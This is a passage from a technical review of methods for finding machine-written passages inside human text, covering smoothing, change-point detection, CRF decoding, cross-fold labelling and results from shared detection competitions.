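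Encoders with longer limits avoid some of this. ModernBERT accepts 8,192 tokens. DeBERTa can also process long texts, but its original software stores several tables with an entry for every pair of tokens, so doubling the length quadruples the memory needed. Shtopko and colleagues' version does not store these tables and is ten times faster at 4,096 tokens. It works with existing DeBERTa models, so a tagger does not need retraining to use it.

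### Accurate tags, broken passages

A model can tag tokens very accurately and still identify passages poorly. Sai Teja and colleagues' best model labelled 98% of tokens correctly but found only 46% of the machine passages, even though a predicted passage needed only a 30% overlap with the true one to count. Overlap here is the number of tokens in both passages divided by the number in at least one of them.

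Sai Teja and colleagues attribute the gap to boundaries that are one or two tokens off. That explanation doesn't fit their overlap measure, since a 40-token passage marked two tokens late still overlaps by 90%. They also report that 82% of passages match at an overlap threshold of 50%, but their main results give 44% at the same threshold.

Stray tags are a more likely cause. Suppose a tagger marks a 100-token machine passage correctly except for three evenly spaced tokens, which it labels human. The tagger is 97% accurate on that passage, but it splits the passage into four pieces of about 24 tokens, and none reaches an overlap of 30%. Missing many very short passages could produce the same scores. In either case, an editor who relied on the marked passages would get a much worse result than the token accuracy suggests.

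### Voting and smoothing

The easiest way to remove stray tags is to give every token in a sentence the sentence's majority tag, but this also erases any machine-written phrase that fills less than half of its sentence. For documents with a single switch between human and machine text, Kadiyala used a lighter rule that counts a change of tag as the boundary only if the next token also has the new tag. With every encoder he tried, this gave better results than accepting the first change.

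Lu and colleagues smooth the scores by taking a weighted average of each token's score and its neighbours' scores. The result depends on the weights and the width of the window. They recommend triangular weights, which are highest for the token itself and fall steadily on both sides. For a window of five tokens, the weights are 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. If one token has a machine probability of 0.9 and its neighbours have 0.1, its smoothed score is 0.37, so it is no longer tagged as machine-written. If two adjacent tokens have 0.9 and the tokens around them have 0.1, each of the two gets 0.54 and is still tagged as machine-written.

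A wider smoothing window removes more noise, but it also removes longer insertions. Lu and colleagues smooth probability scores with a fixed window of 15 tokens. Applying the same window to a tagger's probabilities would erase a four-token insertion scored at 0.9 among human tokens scored at 0.1. With a five-token insertion, only the middle three tokens would remain marked.

Lu and colleagues derive an upper limit on the expected squared error of a smoothed score, which makes the trade-off explicit:

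error ≤ Δ²π² + 2κσ² / n

In the first term, Δ is the difference between the average human and machine scores, and π is the share of the weight that falls on tokens by the other author. This term is zero until the window crosses a boundary. In the second term, σ² is the noise in a single score, κ measures how strongly nearby scores depend on each other, and n is the effective number of tokens in the average. Widening the window reduces the second term and, near a boundary, increases the first.

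In their experiments, a 15-token triangular window raised the AUC more in stories with longer blocks. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.93 when the model completed each block of 16 sentences, but only from 0.61 to 0.73 with blocks of two sentences.

Lu and colleagues also let the window's width vary. For each token, the program tries wider and wider windows and computes a margin of error for each average. It keeps the widest window whose average is still compatible with the averages from all the narrower ones, so the window should shrink near a boundary. This raised the AUC to 0.95 on the longest blocks but did not improve it on the shortest, where it was 0.72.

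### Change-point detection

Smoothing still leaves a decision for every token. Change-point detection instead looks for the places where the average score shifts, and so produces passages directly. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, apply it mainly to sentence scores, though it also works on tokens. For every possible cut, they compute

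C = √[n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)] × |mean before the cut − mean after it|

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sentences on each side. Suppose six sentences have machine scores of 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. A cut after the third gives 1.22 × 0.6 = 0.73. Cuts after the second and fourth give 0.61 and 0.52, so the third is the best place. To find several switches, the program searches many random stretches of the document, cuts in the shortest one where C passes a threshold, and repeats the search on both sides.

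Li and colleagues improve this by giving noisy scores less weight, so in practice long sentences count more than short ones. They also prove that the basic method can be expected to find all the switches if the squared difference between human and machine scores, multiplied by the length of the shortest passage, is large compared with the noise. If a new generator writes more like a person and halves the difference in scores, the shortest passage has to be four times as long to meet the same condition.

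*LA-CPD* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares different ways of dividing a whole document into passages. It uses dynamic programming to find the best positions for each number of cuts without trying every combination. A penalty for each extra cut then determines how many to keep. On text written partly by GPT-5.5, its sentence accuracy was 0.796, compared with 0.747 for Li and colleagues' weighted method with a similar penalty. But it cannot mark off a passage shorter than a minimum length that the user sets.

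Both methods are also weak on fully human documents. After cutting, they sort the passages into two groups by average score and label the higher group as machine. If noise produces a single false cut in a human essay, they will usually label one side of the cut as machine, however low its score. A token tagger's probabilities have a fixed meaning, so a program could avoid this problem by using change-point detection to find the passages and then labelling a passage as machine only if its average probability is above 0.5.

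### Conditional random fields and the Viterbi algorithm

A CRF builds the preference for unbroken passages into the tagger and learns its strength from the training data. It gives every possible sequence of labels y₁, …, yₙ a score:

s(y) = Σₜ o(t, yₜ) + Σₜ T(yₜ, yₜ₊₁)

The first sum contains the emission scores, which come from the linear layer and measure how well each label suits each token. The second contains the transition scores from T, which has an entry for each pair of neighbouring labels, such as human followed by machine. Training minimises log Σ exp s(y′) − s(y), where y is the correct label sequence and the sum runs over all possible sequences y′. The loss therefore scores the whole sequence at once instead of adding up a separate loss for each token.

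Six tokens have 64 possible label sequences, but 512 tokens have more than 10¹⁵⁴. The Viterbi algorithm finds the highest-scoring one without listing them all. At each token, it keeps the best score of any sequence so far that ends in "human" and the best score of any that ends in "machine".

In this invented example, staying with the same author scores 0 and changing author scores −2.

| | We | parked | beside | a | luminous | lake |
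|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emission score, human | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Emission score, machine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Best total ending in human | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Best total ending in machine | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |

Taken alone, "luminous" has a machine probability of 73%, so a tagger without a CRF would mark it. Before "luminous", the Viterbi algorithm's best totals are 10 for a sequence ending in human and 6 for one ending in machine. Labelling "luminous" machine gives 10 − 2 + 1 = 9 if the previous word was labelled human and 6 + 1 = 7 if it was labelled machine, so the algorithm keeps the 9. At "lake", switching back to human gives 9 − 2 + 2 = 9, while staying human throughout gives 10 + 2 = 12, the highest total. Tracing the choices backwards from 12 labels all six words human.

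That is the right answer if a person wrote "luminous", but if a model inserted it, the CRF has removed a correct tag. In this example, a machine passage in the middle of human text involves two changes of author, which together subtract 4 points from the score. Five consecutive words as suspicious as "luminous" would outweigh that penalty, but four would only equal it. A single word would need a machine probability above 98%. At the end of a text, where there is only one change, three words as suspicious as "luminous" would be enough.

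The transition scores also depend on how researchers built the training texts. If authorship changes only once every few hundred tokens, training is likely to give label changes low scores. The CRF may then remove the tags on scattered one-word edits made by a model polishing human prose. A CRF trained on such edits would penalize label changes less and leave more stray tags in other documents. The decoding step can therefore fail to transfer even when the encoder's probabilities are still good.

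Kadiyala credits CRFs with much of his system's performance, but they don't guarantee that predicted passages match real ones. In DAMASHA, RoBERTa with a CRF found 32% of the machine passages, but only 0.5% of its predicted passages matched a real one. If each match was one to one, it predicted about 64 passages for every real one. Adding a network layer that passes information along the text in both directions raised the share of matching predictions to 33%.

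### Adding style cues to the encoder

Everything up to this point relies on what the encoder learns from the words. Sai Teja and colleagues also give their tagger explicit measurements of style, mainly to withstand attempts to evade detection by misspelling words, swapping punctuation or inserting invisible characters. Such changes alter the tokens but barely alter the text for a reader. Their component, Info-Mask, works in four steps:

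1. For each token, a program measures five features: how predictable the token is to a language model, the mix of parts of speech, the density of punctuation, the variety of vocabulary and the readability of the text.
2. A small network turns these five numbers into a style vector.
3. An attention layer, which lets each token's style vector draw on the others, combines them and reduces the result to one number mₜ between 0 and 1.
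4. The tagger multiplies the first encoder's vector for the token by mₜ.

The second encoder processes these rescaled vectors, and a CRF chooses the labels. Info-Mask therefore uses the style measurements only to set how strongly each token influences these later steps, not as extra features in the token's vector. A token with mₜ = 0.9 keeps most of its vector, while one with mₜ = 0.1 keeps very little. The values also show which words had the most influence. When Sai Teja and colleagues hid the tenth of tokens with the highest values, the share of passages found fell from 47% to 33%. Hiding the lowest tenth reduced it by only one point.

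With the same training methods, adding Info-Mask modestly raised the share of real passages found, from 42% to 45%, and the share of predicted passages that were real, from 36% to 41%. Each epoch took 29% longer. Sai Teja and colleagues report a statistically significant rise in the second measure from 26% to 41%, but that comparison also includes improvements to the training procedure, so it doesn't test Info-Mask alone.

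The five features seem to help only in combination. Versions of Info-Mask with a single feature found 36–39% of passages, fewer than the 42% the model found with no mask. The model also found only 36% with a mask learned from the encoder's own vectors instead of style measurements.

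## Cross-fold labelling and other guards against overfitting

A tagger can score well on its training texts by learning how machine writing differs from human writing or by memorising the texts. Memorising doesn't help with new documents, and a tagger that relies on it is overfitted. In cross-fold labelling, each text is labelled by a tagger that was not trained on it, so having memorised that text can't raise the score.

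### Why training scores are too high

Training pushes the tagger's probability for each label in the dataset towards 1, even if the label is wrong or unpredictable. This continues after the tagger already predicts the label, because raising the probability from 0.90 to 0.99 still cuts the loss from 0.11 to 0.01.

Suppose a generator wrote 30% of the occurrences of "the" in a dataset, and nothing in the surrounding text shows which ones. On a new text, the best estimate for each "the" is 0.3, which gives an average loss of 0.61. On a memorised training text, the tagger can give each "the" a probability close to 0 or 1 and bring the loss near zero. Its probabilities for the training text are then far more certain than the evidence justifies.

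In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) tracked this process in taggers that find names of people, places and organisations. They changed up to half of the training labels at random and fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. At first, training and validation scores rose together. Both then levelled off for several epochs, during which BERT did not fit the false labels. After that it gradually memorised them, so training scores rose while validation scores fell. With 30% of the labels changed, validation performance during this plateau was 0.9% lower than with clean labels.

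When all the labels were correct, BERT's validation F1 did not fall however long it trained. That is reassuring for mixed texts with exact labels, but F1 depends only on which label has the highest probability, so the probabilities could still have become too extreme. Random errors are also easier for a model to ignore than real annotators' mistakes, which models in *NoiseBench* (2024) began to memorise immediately.

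### The procedure, with 10,000 documents

Cross-fold labelling has five steps:

1. Divide the documents at random into K equal folds, D₁ to D_K.
2. For each fold Dₖ, take a fresh copy of the pretrained encoder and train a tagger f₋ₖ on all the other folds.
3. Use f₋ₖ to label the documents in Dₖ. For token t of document i, store the probability p̃ᵢₜ = f₋ₖ(xᵢ)ₜ.
4. Pool the stored probabilities, so that every token has one from a tagger that did not train on its document.
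5. Use the pooled probabilities for an analysis or to help train a final tagger.

With 10,000 documents and K = 5, each fold has 2,000 documents. The first tagger trains on the 8,000 documents in folds 2 to 5 and labels fold 1. The second trains on folds 1, 3, 4 and 5 and labels fold 2, and so on. The table compares the computation this takes with that of training one tagger the usual way.

| Procedure | Training runs | Documents processed per epoch | Relative cost |
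|---|---|---|---|
| One tagger trained on everything | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Five folds | 5 | 40,000 | 4 |
| Five folds and a final tagger | 6 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Ten folds and a final tagger | 11 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Ten folds, repeated for three random divisions, and a final tagger | 31 | 280,000 | 28 |

Labelling adds only one pass over the 10,000 documents. Each fold's tagger trains on 20% fewer documents than the final tagger, so the pooled scores may slightly understate the final tagger's performance. Using more folds reduces this difference but takes more compute.

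Early stopping ends training when scores on validation texts stop improving. The validation texts for the first tagger have to come from its 8,000 training documents, because if a researcher picks the epoch at which the tagger does best on fold 1, fold 1 has influenced the tagger that labels it.

When the original labels are exact, the final tagger should still train on them, because predictions contain less information. The pooled probabilities are more useful for setting parameters applied after the encoder, such as the threshold, temperature or smoothing window. An overfitted tagger makes almost no stray tags on its own training texts, so a smoothing window chosen on those texts would smooth too little.

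Machine-learning competitors call the pooled values out-of-fold predictions, and statisticians call a closely related method cross-fitting. *DIALOG-22 RuATD Generated Text Detection* (2022) describes a document-level use in a Russian competition. The team trained five pretrained models on five folds each and used the out-of-fold predictions to train a logistic regression that combines the models. If the regression had been trained on scores for texts the models had already seen in training, it would probably have given too much weight to whichever model memorised the most.

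### How much it helps a token tagger

No published study appears to have compared human/machine token taggers trained with and without cross-fold labelling. In *Utilizing an Ensemble Model with Anomalous Label Smoothing*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2024) list n-fold validation among the techniques used for their tagger, which placed second in a competition on scientific papers, but they don't report its effect.

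The closest measurement comes from taggers that find names. In *CrossWeigh*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2019) looked for labelling mistakes using ten folds and three random divisions of the data. They counted how often the held-out prediction for a sentence disagreed with its labels, and multiplied the sentence's weight in the final training run by 0.7 for each disagreement, so a sentence with three disagreements counted about a third as much as one with none.

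They also removed every sentence containing "Chicago", for example, from a fold's training data if the held-out fold mentioned "Chicago". Otherwise a tagger could learn a wrong label for "Chicago" from the training sentences and predict it in the held-out ones, where it would match the same labelling mistake.

The full method raised F1 from 92.87 to 93.19. Without the filter, F1 was 92.88, so ordinary cross-fold labelling barely helped. Removing the same number of sentences at random gave an F1 of 93.01. Even with the filter, only 27 of the 100 flagged sentences that Wang and colleagues checked contained a real mistake.

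Studies disagree on whether the filter helps. Wang and Mueller (2022) tried it in *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data* and saw no benefit, partly because it often removed many names. For taggers of this kind, the best evidence for the filter is a gain of a third of a point, which depends on how the folds are built.

### Keeping related texts in the same fold

In AI-text detection, the equivalent of a shared name is a shared source. Koshiba and Ida-Kimura (2026), in *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects*, describe how they handled shared sources in a document-level classifier. They wanted to estimate how many project abstracts from KAKENHI, a Japanese government research grant programme, had been written by a language model.

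Koshiba and Ida-Kimura began with 49,683 human-written project abstracts from 2018 to 2021. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced each abstract to bullet points, and two models, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B, each wrote a new abstract of similar length from those points. Nearly every project therefore had one human abstract and two machine versions. They divided the projects into five folds and kept all the texts from a project in the same fold.

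If Koshiba and Ida-Kimura had divided the texts at random, a held-out abstract would have had at least one of its two relatives in the training folds 96% of the time (1 − 1/5²). They argue that the classifier could then have used the shared research content instead of the style, inflating its score. This seems most likely for machine texts, because two abstracts written from the same bullet points may share phrases that the human original lacks, so memorising one would help to identify the other. For a held-out human abstract, the shared content could instead lower the score, because both its relatives have the machine label. They did not try the random division, so the size of the effect is unknown.

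With grouped folds, the pooled predictions were 99.7% accurate. The classifiers wrongly flagged 278 of the 49,683 human abstracts (0.56%) and missed 149 of the 98,962 machine-generated ones. Koshiba and Ida-Kimura then trained a final classifier on all the texts and applied it to later abstracts. It flagged 0.7% of those from 2022, which predate the release of ChatGPT. The grouped folds had therefore given a realistic estimate of the false positive rate on new human texts of the same kind.

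Leakage between folds can be more direct in mixed texts. Each human document in Bsharat and colleagues' corpus has eight edited versions, and a sentence that the model edits late appears word for word in several of them. If these versions fall into different folds, a tagger could label every memorised sentence human and everything else machine, and score very well without learning anything about style. All versions of a document therefore belong in one fold, and so do overlapping windows from the same long text.

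### Why folds are no test of a new generator

All five KAKENHI classifiers were trained on abstracts by Qwen3 and Swallow, then labelled other abstracts by the same two models. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show how well they detect text from GPT, Claude or Gemini, which researchers may well use. The final classifier flagged 19.2% of the abstracts from 2026, but nobody knows how many machine-written abstracts it missed. Koshiba and Ida-Kimura acknowledge that they have not tested other generators.

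To measure transfer, researchers have to leave a whole generator or domain out of training:

| Left out of training | What the score estimates |
|---|---|
| Random texts | Performance on texts whose relatives the tagger may have memorised |
| Random groups of related texts | Performance on new documents from familiar generators and domains |
| All texts by one generator | Performance on a new generator in familiar domains |
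| All texts from one domain | Performance on a new domain with familiar generators |

Leaving out one generator at a time need not take more compute than ordinary five-fold labelling. With 10,000 documents split equally among five generators, both take five training runs on 8,000 documents each. But if all five generators rewrote the same human texts, the run that leaves out GPT still trains on the sources of GPT's texts and on the other generators' versions of them. A strict test also excludes from training the source of every test text and all versions of that source.

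Su and colleagues tested token taggers by holding out one generator or one domain at a time from training. Their DeBERTa tagger did fairly well in both tests but poorly on a dataset whose texts had been revised by a different method. Holding out a generator therefore tests transfer only among texts made in the same way.

### Finding wrong labels

Held-out predictions can also expose mistakes in the dataset. Wang and Mueller score each label by the probability a held-out model assigns to it. A token labelled human with a machine probability of 0.95 gets a score of 0.05, so its label needs checking. The same predictions can supply texts for hard-negative mining, which retrains a detector on human texts it wrongly flagged.

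Wang and Mueller rank each sentence by its lowest token score. This was the best of eleven methods at finding sentences with a wrongly labelled name. It would probably work less well for authorship labels, because almost every long human document has at least one token that looks machine-written by chance. Averaging the scores over a passage or document should be more useful, especially since a fault in preparing the data can mislabel whole texts.

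In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) found a fault of that kind in DetectRL, a 2024 benchmark for document-level detectors. In one of its prepared evaluation sets, 336 of the 1,008 records labelled human contained machine text. In the matching training set, 10,847 of 32,574 records had the wrong label. A perfect detector would flag those 336 evaluation records and be given a false positive rate of 33%.

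Shill and Nandi confirmed the fault by matching records to the original corpus and comparing their three-character sequences, without using held-out predictions. A simple calculation suggests that held-out predictions could also have exposed it. Suppose a training set has 300 records labelled machine, all correctly, and 300 labelled human, of which 100 are really machine text. Of the 400 machine texts, 75% have the machine label. A held-out classifier that recognises machine text but can't tell which texts are mislabelled would give all 400 a machine probability of about 0.75. It would therefore give the human label a probability of about 0.25 for the 100 mislabelled records and close to 1 for the real human texts. An overfitted classifier applied to its own training texts could give that label a probability close to 1 for all 300 records labelled human, which would hide the fault.

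The calculation assumes that the errors follow no pattern. If all 100 mislabelled texts came from one generator, the classifiers in every fold could learn that this generator's texts are human, and their predictions would agree with the wrong labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports this problem in a collection of 400,000 scanned documents. The errors were frequent and consistent across the training, validation and test data, so models learned them and were confident in the wrong labels. The audit concludes that only human review could establish the error rate. For constructed texts, it is better to compare each record with its source, as Shill and Nandi did.

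Tänzer and colleagues found a check that needs only one training run. They sorted the training examples into two clusters by their loss, which identified the false labels with an F1 above 90%. But the false labels were random, which makes them much easier to find than systematic errors.

### More training data

A larger training set makes memorising harder but doesn't always improve transfer. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a document-level detector on 1.55 million texts from several benchmarks, including RAID, which contains some texts altered to evade detection. They then trained the same detector on RAID's complete training set of 9.38 million texts, which gave it about six times as much adversarial data.

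| Test | 1.55 million texts | 9.38 million texts |
|---|---|---|
| RAID hidden test: recall at a 1% false positive rate | 96.57% | 97.12% |
| MAGE: recall at a 1% false positive rate | 91.99% | 88.57% |
| Average balanced accuracy on three other test sets, including MAGE | 93.14% | 92.45% |

The 0.55-point gain on RAID is too small to trust, because three runs of one configuration with different random seeds spanned 10.68 points on the same measure. The 3.42-point loss on MAGE, a benchmark with 27 generators, is larger than the margin of error that Mady and colleagues report. But they trained each version only once, so chance differences between runs could explain part of the loss.

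RAID is also less varied than its size suggests. It contains only 13,371 different human articles, which it repeats with different alterations. Training a detector on the complete set therefore adds many altered copies but not much more human writing.

Removing duplicates can also make a detector worse. Some of RAID's altered texts contain look-alike letters from other alphabets or invisible characters. When Mady and colleagues converted a sample of 1,892 RAID texts to ordinary characters, only 1,223 distinct texts remained. A detector trained on the converted and deduplicated texts had a recall of 79.5% on the unconverted hidden test set, compared with 93.8% for one trained on the original texts. The best version was trained on the original texts and converted characters only when classifying new ones.

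*Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) reports that adversarial training, which adds altered texts to the training data, consistently made detectors more robust. Their performance still fell on adversarial texts from GPT-5.1, a generator not used in training.

Early stopping depends on the choice of validation texts. Mady and colleagues used too many MAGE texts to validate an early version of their detector, so they chose a poor stopping point, which lowered its score on another benchmark by three points. The mix of texts can also change which encoder scores best. RoBERTa beat BERT by nine points on their validation texts but trailed it by nineteen on RAID's hidden test.

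### Token probabilities instead of words

Plyler, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SENTRA* that trained detectors generalise poorly because they overfit to the particular words in their training documents. Detectors based on token probabilities avoid this, but most use simple formulas that discard much of the information. SENTRA, a document-level detector, instead uses an encoder trained on the probabilities. The encoder never receives the words, so it can't memorise them.

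Two fixed language models, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, first process the text. Each gives every token tᵢ a value that measures how unexpected it is after the preceding tokens:

ℓᵢ = −log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

SENTRA's encoder receives only these two numbers for each token. If "Chicago" in one text and "Geneva" in another are equally predictable to both models, the encoder gets the same input for both, so it can't learn to label texts as human because they are about Chicago.

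Plyler and colleagues tested this by leaving out whole domains or generators. The table gives the average AUC for SENTRA, for a RoBERTa classifier that receives the words, and for Binoculars, which applies a fixed formula to probabilities from the same two Falcon models.

| Left out of training | RoBERTa | Binoculars | SENTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains in RAID | 0.909 | 0.820 | 0.925 |
| Domains in M4GT-Bench | 0.882 | 0.891 | 0.930 |
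| Domains in MAGE | 0.883 | 0.617 | 0.942 |
| Generators in MAGE | 0.871 | 0.618 | 0.936 |

On the hardest group of generators in MAGE, RoBERTa's AUC fell to 0.699 and SENTRA's to 0.880. SENTRA's encoder had extra pretraining on 600,000 web texts, but this explains little of its lead on M4GT-Bench, where a version without the extra pretraining reached 0.928.

These results show that SENTRA transfers better than this RoBERTa classifier, but they don't establish that it overfits less. Testing that would require comparing how much each detector's score drops from familiar to unfamiliar texts, and Plyler and colleagues report scores only for unfamiliar texts. They also trained RoBERTa with SENTRA's learning rate of 0.0001, which is two to five times the rate that Su and colleagues and Kadiyala used for DeBERTa, so RoBERTa may have scored lower than it could have. SENTRA also uses two language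 models that are each many times larger than RoBERTa.

Mady and colleagues gave DeBERTa 30 measurements of probability, style and vocabulary in addition to the text itself. These made almost no difference on familiar texts, but they lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate by 23.4 points on SemEval-2024 data.

SENTRA's encoder produces a vector for every token, so a linear layer could turn it into a token tagger, but Plyler and colleagues did not try this. Probability inputs do not always make a detector generalize. SeqXGPT, an earlier detector that also uses them, failed on unseen generators.

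## Shared tasks with hidden test sets

In a shared task, many teams train detectors on the same texts and label the same test texts, whose correct labels the organisers keep secret until the deadline. Researchers who test their own detector can keep changing it until the score improves. Hidden labels largely prevent this, and the common test set makes the teams' scores comparable.

The design is much weaker at showing why a score falls. If the organisers change both the domain and the generator, each team gets a single average that mixes the two effects. The ranking also doesn't show why one team beat another, because teams use different encoders, training methods and rules for turning tags into a boundary.

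Three competitions with token-tagging entries differ in how closely their test texts matched their training texts. SemEval-2024 changed both the domain and the generators between training and test, while DAGPap24, a 2024 competition on scientific papers, kept both the same. *DeSegMa-IT at EVALITA 2026* (Puccetti, Pedrotti and Esuli, 2026) describes an Italian competition whose segmentation task used new articles but the same nine generators.

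| | SemEval-2024 Task 8, subtask C | DAGPap24 | DeSegMa-IT, segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | English peer reviews and student essays | English scientific papers | Italian news |
| Task | Find the one switch from human to machine | Give each token one of four labels | Find the one switch from human to machine |
| Training texts | 3,649 | 5,000 | 19,945 |
| Hidden test texts | 11,123 | 20,000 | 23,211 |
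| Changed in the test | Domain and generators | Neither | Neither |

### SemEval-2024: a new domain and new generators

During the development phase, teams could submit as often as they liked, and a public leaderboard showed their best scores on 505 development texts. They then had about three weeks to label the test texts without feedback, and only each team's last submission counted.

The training and development texts were all peer reviews continued by ChatGPT. The running text of *SemEval-2024 Task 8* gives 5,349 training texts, but its table of the data gives 3,649. Two competing teams also counted 3,649, so the larger number is probably a misprint. The test contained a much wider mix:

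| Test texts | ChatGPT | LLaMA-2 models | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 1,522 | 5,601 | 0 |
| Student essays | 0 | 3,000 | 1,000 |

Only 14% of the test texts matched the training texts in both domain and generator, and the organisers had not told the teams about the essays or the new models. All of these generators date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to how well taggers detect current models.

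Every system with published scores for both the development and test sets did far worse on the test set. Kadiyala's paper reports that the organisers' Longformer baseline had a mean error of 3.53 words on the development set and 21.5 on the test set. The mean error of the winning team, TM-TREK, rose from 2.22 words to 15.68. Only 11 of the 30 teams beat the baseline.

*TM-TREK at SemEval-2024 Task 8* describes the winning system, which combines the outputs of two copies of XLNet trained from different random seeds. Kadiyala came sixth, with an error of 18.54 words, using DeBERTa and a CRF. The CRF worked well for Kadiyala, but adding one to Longformer raised TM-TREK's development error from 3.58 words to 5.86.

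Small differences in the ranking mean little. The second-placed team had an error of 15.94 words, only 0.26 more than the winner, but when the organisers trained DeBERTa three times on the same ChatGPT reviews for *M4GT-Bench*, the test error had a standard deviation of 1.05 words between runs.

### Why the two causes can't be separated

The test set had no essays by ChatGPT, so the scores can't show the effect of changing only the domain. It had reviews by both ChatGPT and LLaMA-2, and comparing scores on these could show the effect of changing only the generator, but the leaderboard gives one average for all 11,123 texts.

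In *M4GT-Bench*, DeBERTa trained on ChatGPT's reviews had an error of 2.53 words on other ChatGPT reviews and 14.96 on reviews by LLaMA-2-7B. A new generator can therefore greatly increase the error even when the domain stays the same. Some of the increase may come from the prompt, since the organisers used two prompts with LLaMA-2-7B and this result covers only one.

On the complete test, the same tagger's error was 19.67 words. Without the two groups of reviews with known scores, the average error on the remaining 8,566 texts was about 23 words. If the remaining LLaMA-2 reviews were as hard as the ones with a known score, the error on the essays would have been about 33 words. The new domain would then be a major cause too, but nobody has checked whether those reviews were equally hard.

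Large errors were also more common on the essays. *DeepPavlov at SemEval-2024 Task 8* examined the 276 test texts on which its best tagger missed the switch by more than 100 tokens. These included 75 reviews, about 1% of the reviews in the test, compared with 5% of the essays. The team suspected that the students' spelling and punctuation errors confused a tagger trained on more formal prose. But GPT-4, a new generator, wrote only essays, so the change of generator could account for some of the difference.

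The baseline's drop may be understated. Its test error of 21.54 words exactly matches the figure *M4GT-Bench* reports for a Longformer trained on reviews by both ChatGPT and LLaMA-2-7B. When the Longformer was trained only on ChatGPT's reviews, which were all the teams had, the error was 25.14. If the leaderboard used the model trained on both, the baseline had already seen text from one of the supposedly unseen generators.

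### DAGPap24: a test from the same sources

DAGPap24's four labels were human, ChatGPT, synonym replacement and machine summary. The test papers came from the same sources as the training papers, and scores barely changed between the development set and the hidden test set. Zhao and colleagues, who came second, had an F1 of 0.9948 on the development set and 0.9944 on the test set. Gritsai and colleagues, who came fifth with a quite different system, scored 0.96 on both.

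Zhao and colleagues combined several encoders by majority vote. Because 99.5% of the single-label passages in the training papers were longer than 20 tokens, they also replaced any shorter run of tags with the label of a neighbouring passage, repeating this with windows of 10, 20 and, in some versions, 30 tokens. This relabelling and a better way of cutting papers into chunks together raised the F1 of DeBERTa-v3-large from 0.897 to 0.992 on the development papers.

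Half of the ChatGPT passages in the training set had more than 382 tokens, and the rule also worked on the test set because its passages were similarly long. Like other kinds of smoothing, the rule would erase a correctly tagged short insertion, but with passages this long, that barely affects the F1 of 0.99.

Hiding the labels doesn't remove shortcuts from the texts. Gritsai and colleagues noticed that the summarised passages contained obvious stray symbols. SemEval's texts had similar clues. *DeepPavlov at SemEval-2024 Task 8* describes machine continuations that open with three quotation marks or repeat the human opening.

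### DeSegMa-IT: familiar generators, but still a hard task

For the Italian task, Puccetti and colleagues removed up to three sentences from the start of a news article, kept the next 64 to 512 characters, and had one of nine models continue the text. Teams had to find the first machine-written character. They could submit up to ten runs and have the best one count. This weakens the hidden test set's protection against tuning, but each team submitted only one or two runs for this task.

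The UniTor team, from the University of Rome Tor Vergata, used an encoder trained mainly on English. *UniTor at DeSegMa-It* (Borazio, De Luca and colleagues, 2026) also reports a version with a multilingual encoder, which the team tested after the deadline.

| Entry | What it used | Mean error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic Gradient Descenders | UmBERTo, an Italian encoder | 52.54 |
| MINDS | Italian BERT | 56.53 |
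| Organisers' baseline | Multilingual DeBERTa-v3, with only the classifier trained | 57.56 |
| UniTor, after the deadline | Multilingual ModernBERT, base size | 60.58 |
| Gradient Descenders | Italian DeBERTa | 62.66 |
| UniTor, as submitted | ModernBERT, large size | 81.60 |
| Nicla | Regression on a vector for the text, without token labels | 102.04 |

Borazio and colleagues equate 81.6 characters with about 13 words, so the winner's error was about 8 words. TM-TREK's error on SemEval's development reviews was 2.2 words, and those texts also came from a familiar domain and generator. A large boundary error can therefore result from a hard task rather than poor transfer.

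In the training texts, the switch came at character 264 on average, with a standard deviation of 117. A baseline that always guesses character 264 would therefore have a mean error of at most 117 characters, or about 100 if the switch points were evenly spread. Nicla's entry was no better than this baseline. Borazio and colleagues also adapted Fast-DetectGPT to find the switch from token probabilities, but its error of 158 characters was worse than the baseline's. They compared it with guessing the middle of each document, which has an error of 695 characters and makes the method look much better than it is.

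UniTor's tagger gives each token a machine probability pᵢ. It then places the switch after the token k that maximises

Score(k) = Σᵢ≤ₖ log(1 − pᵢ) + Σᵢ>ₖ log pᵢ

The first sum is higher when the tokens before the switch look human, and the second is higher when the tokens after it look machine-written. Suppose five tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. Taking the first token above 0.5 would put the switch before the second token. The formula puts it before the fourth, which scores −1.57 compared with −2.55 for the second, because one doubtful token can't outweigh the others. The winning team used the simpler rule, so UniTor's more careful choice of boundary was not enough to make up for its encoder.

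Replacing that encoder with the multilingual one cut the error by more than 25%. Borazio and colleagues conclude that locating a switch requires knowledge of the language's grammar and word forms. The top two entries, both built on Italian encoders, support this. But UniTor also went from a large encoder to a smaller one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining language. Italian pretraining also wasn't sufficient, since the Italian DeBERTa did worse than the multilingual baseline. The baseline's result is surprising because its encoder wasn't trained for the task, which Su and colleagues had found greatly reduces accuracy on English texts.

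Some generators were also harder than others. The teams' average error was close to 40 characters for gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, but over 70 for SmolLM3-3B and the Italian model Minerva-7B. A tagger's score could therefore change noticeably if the organisers changed only the proportions of familiar generators.

### What a matched score predicts

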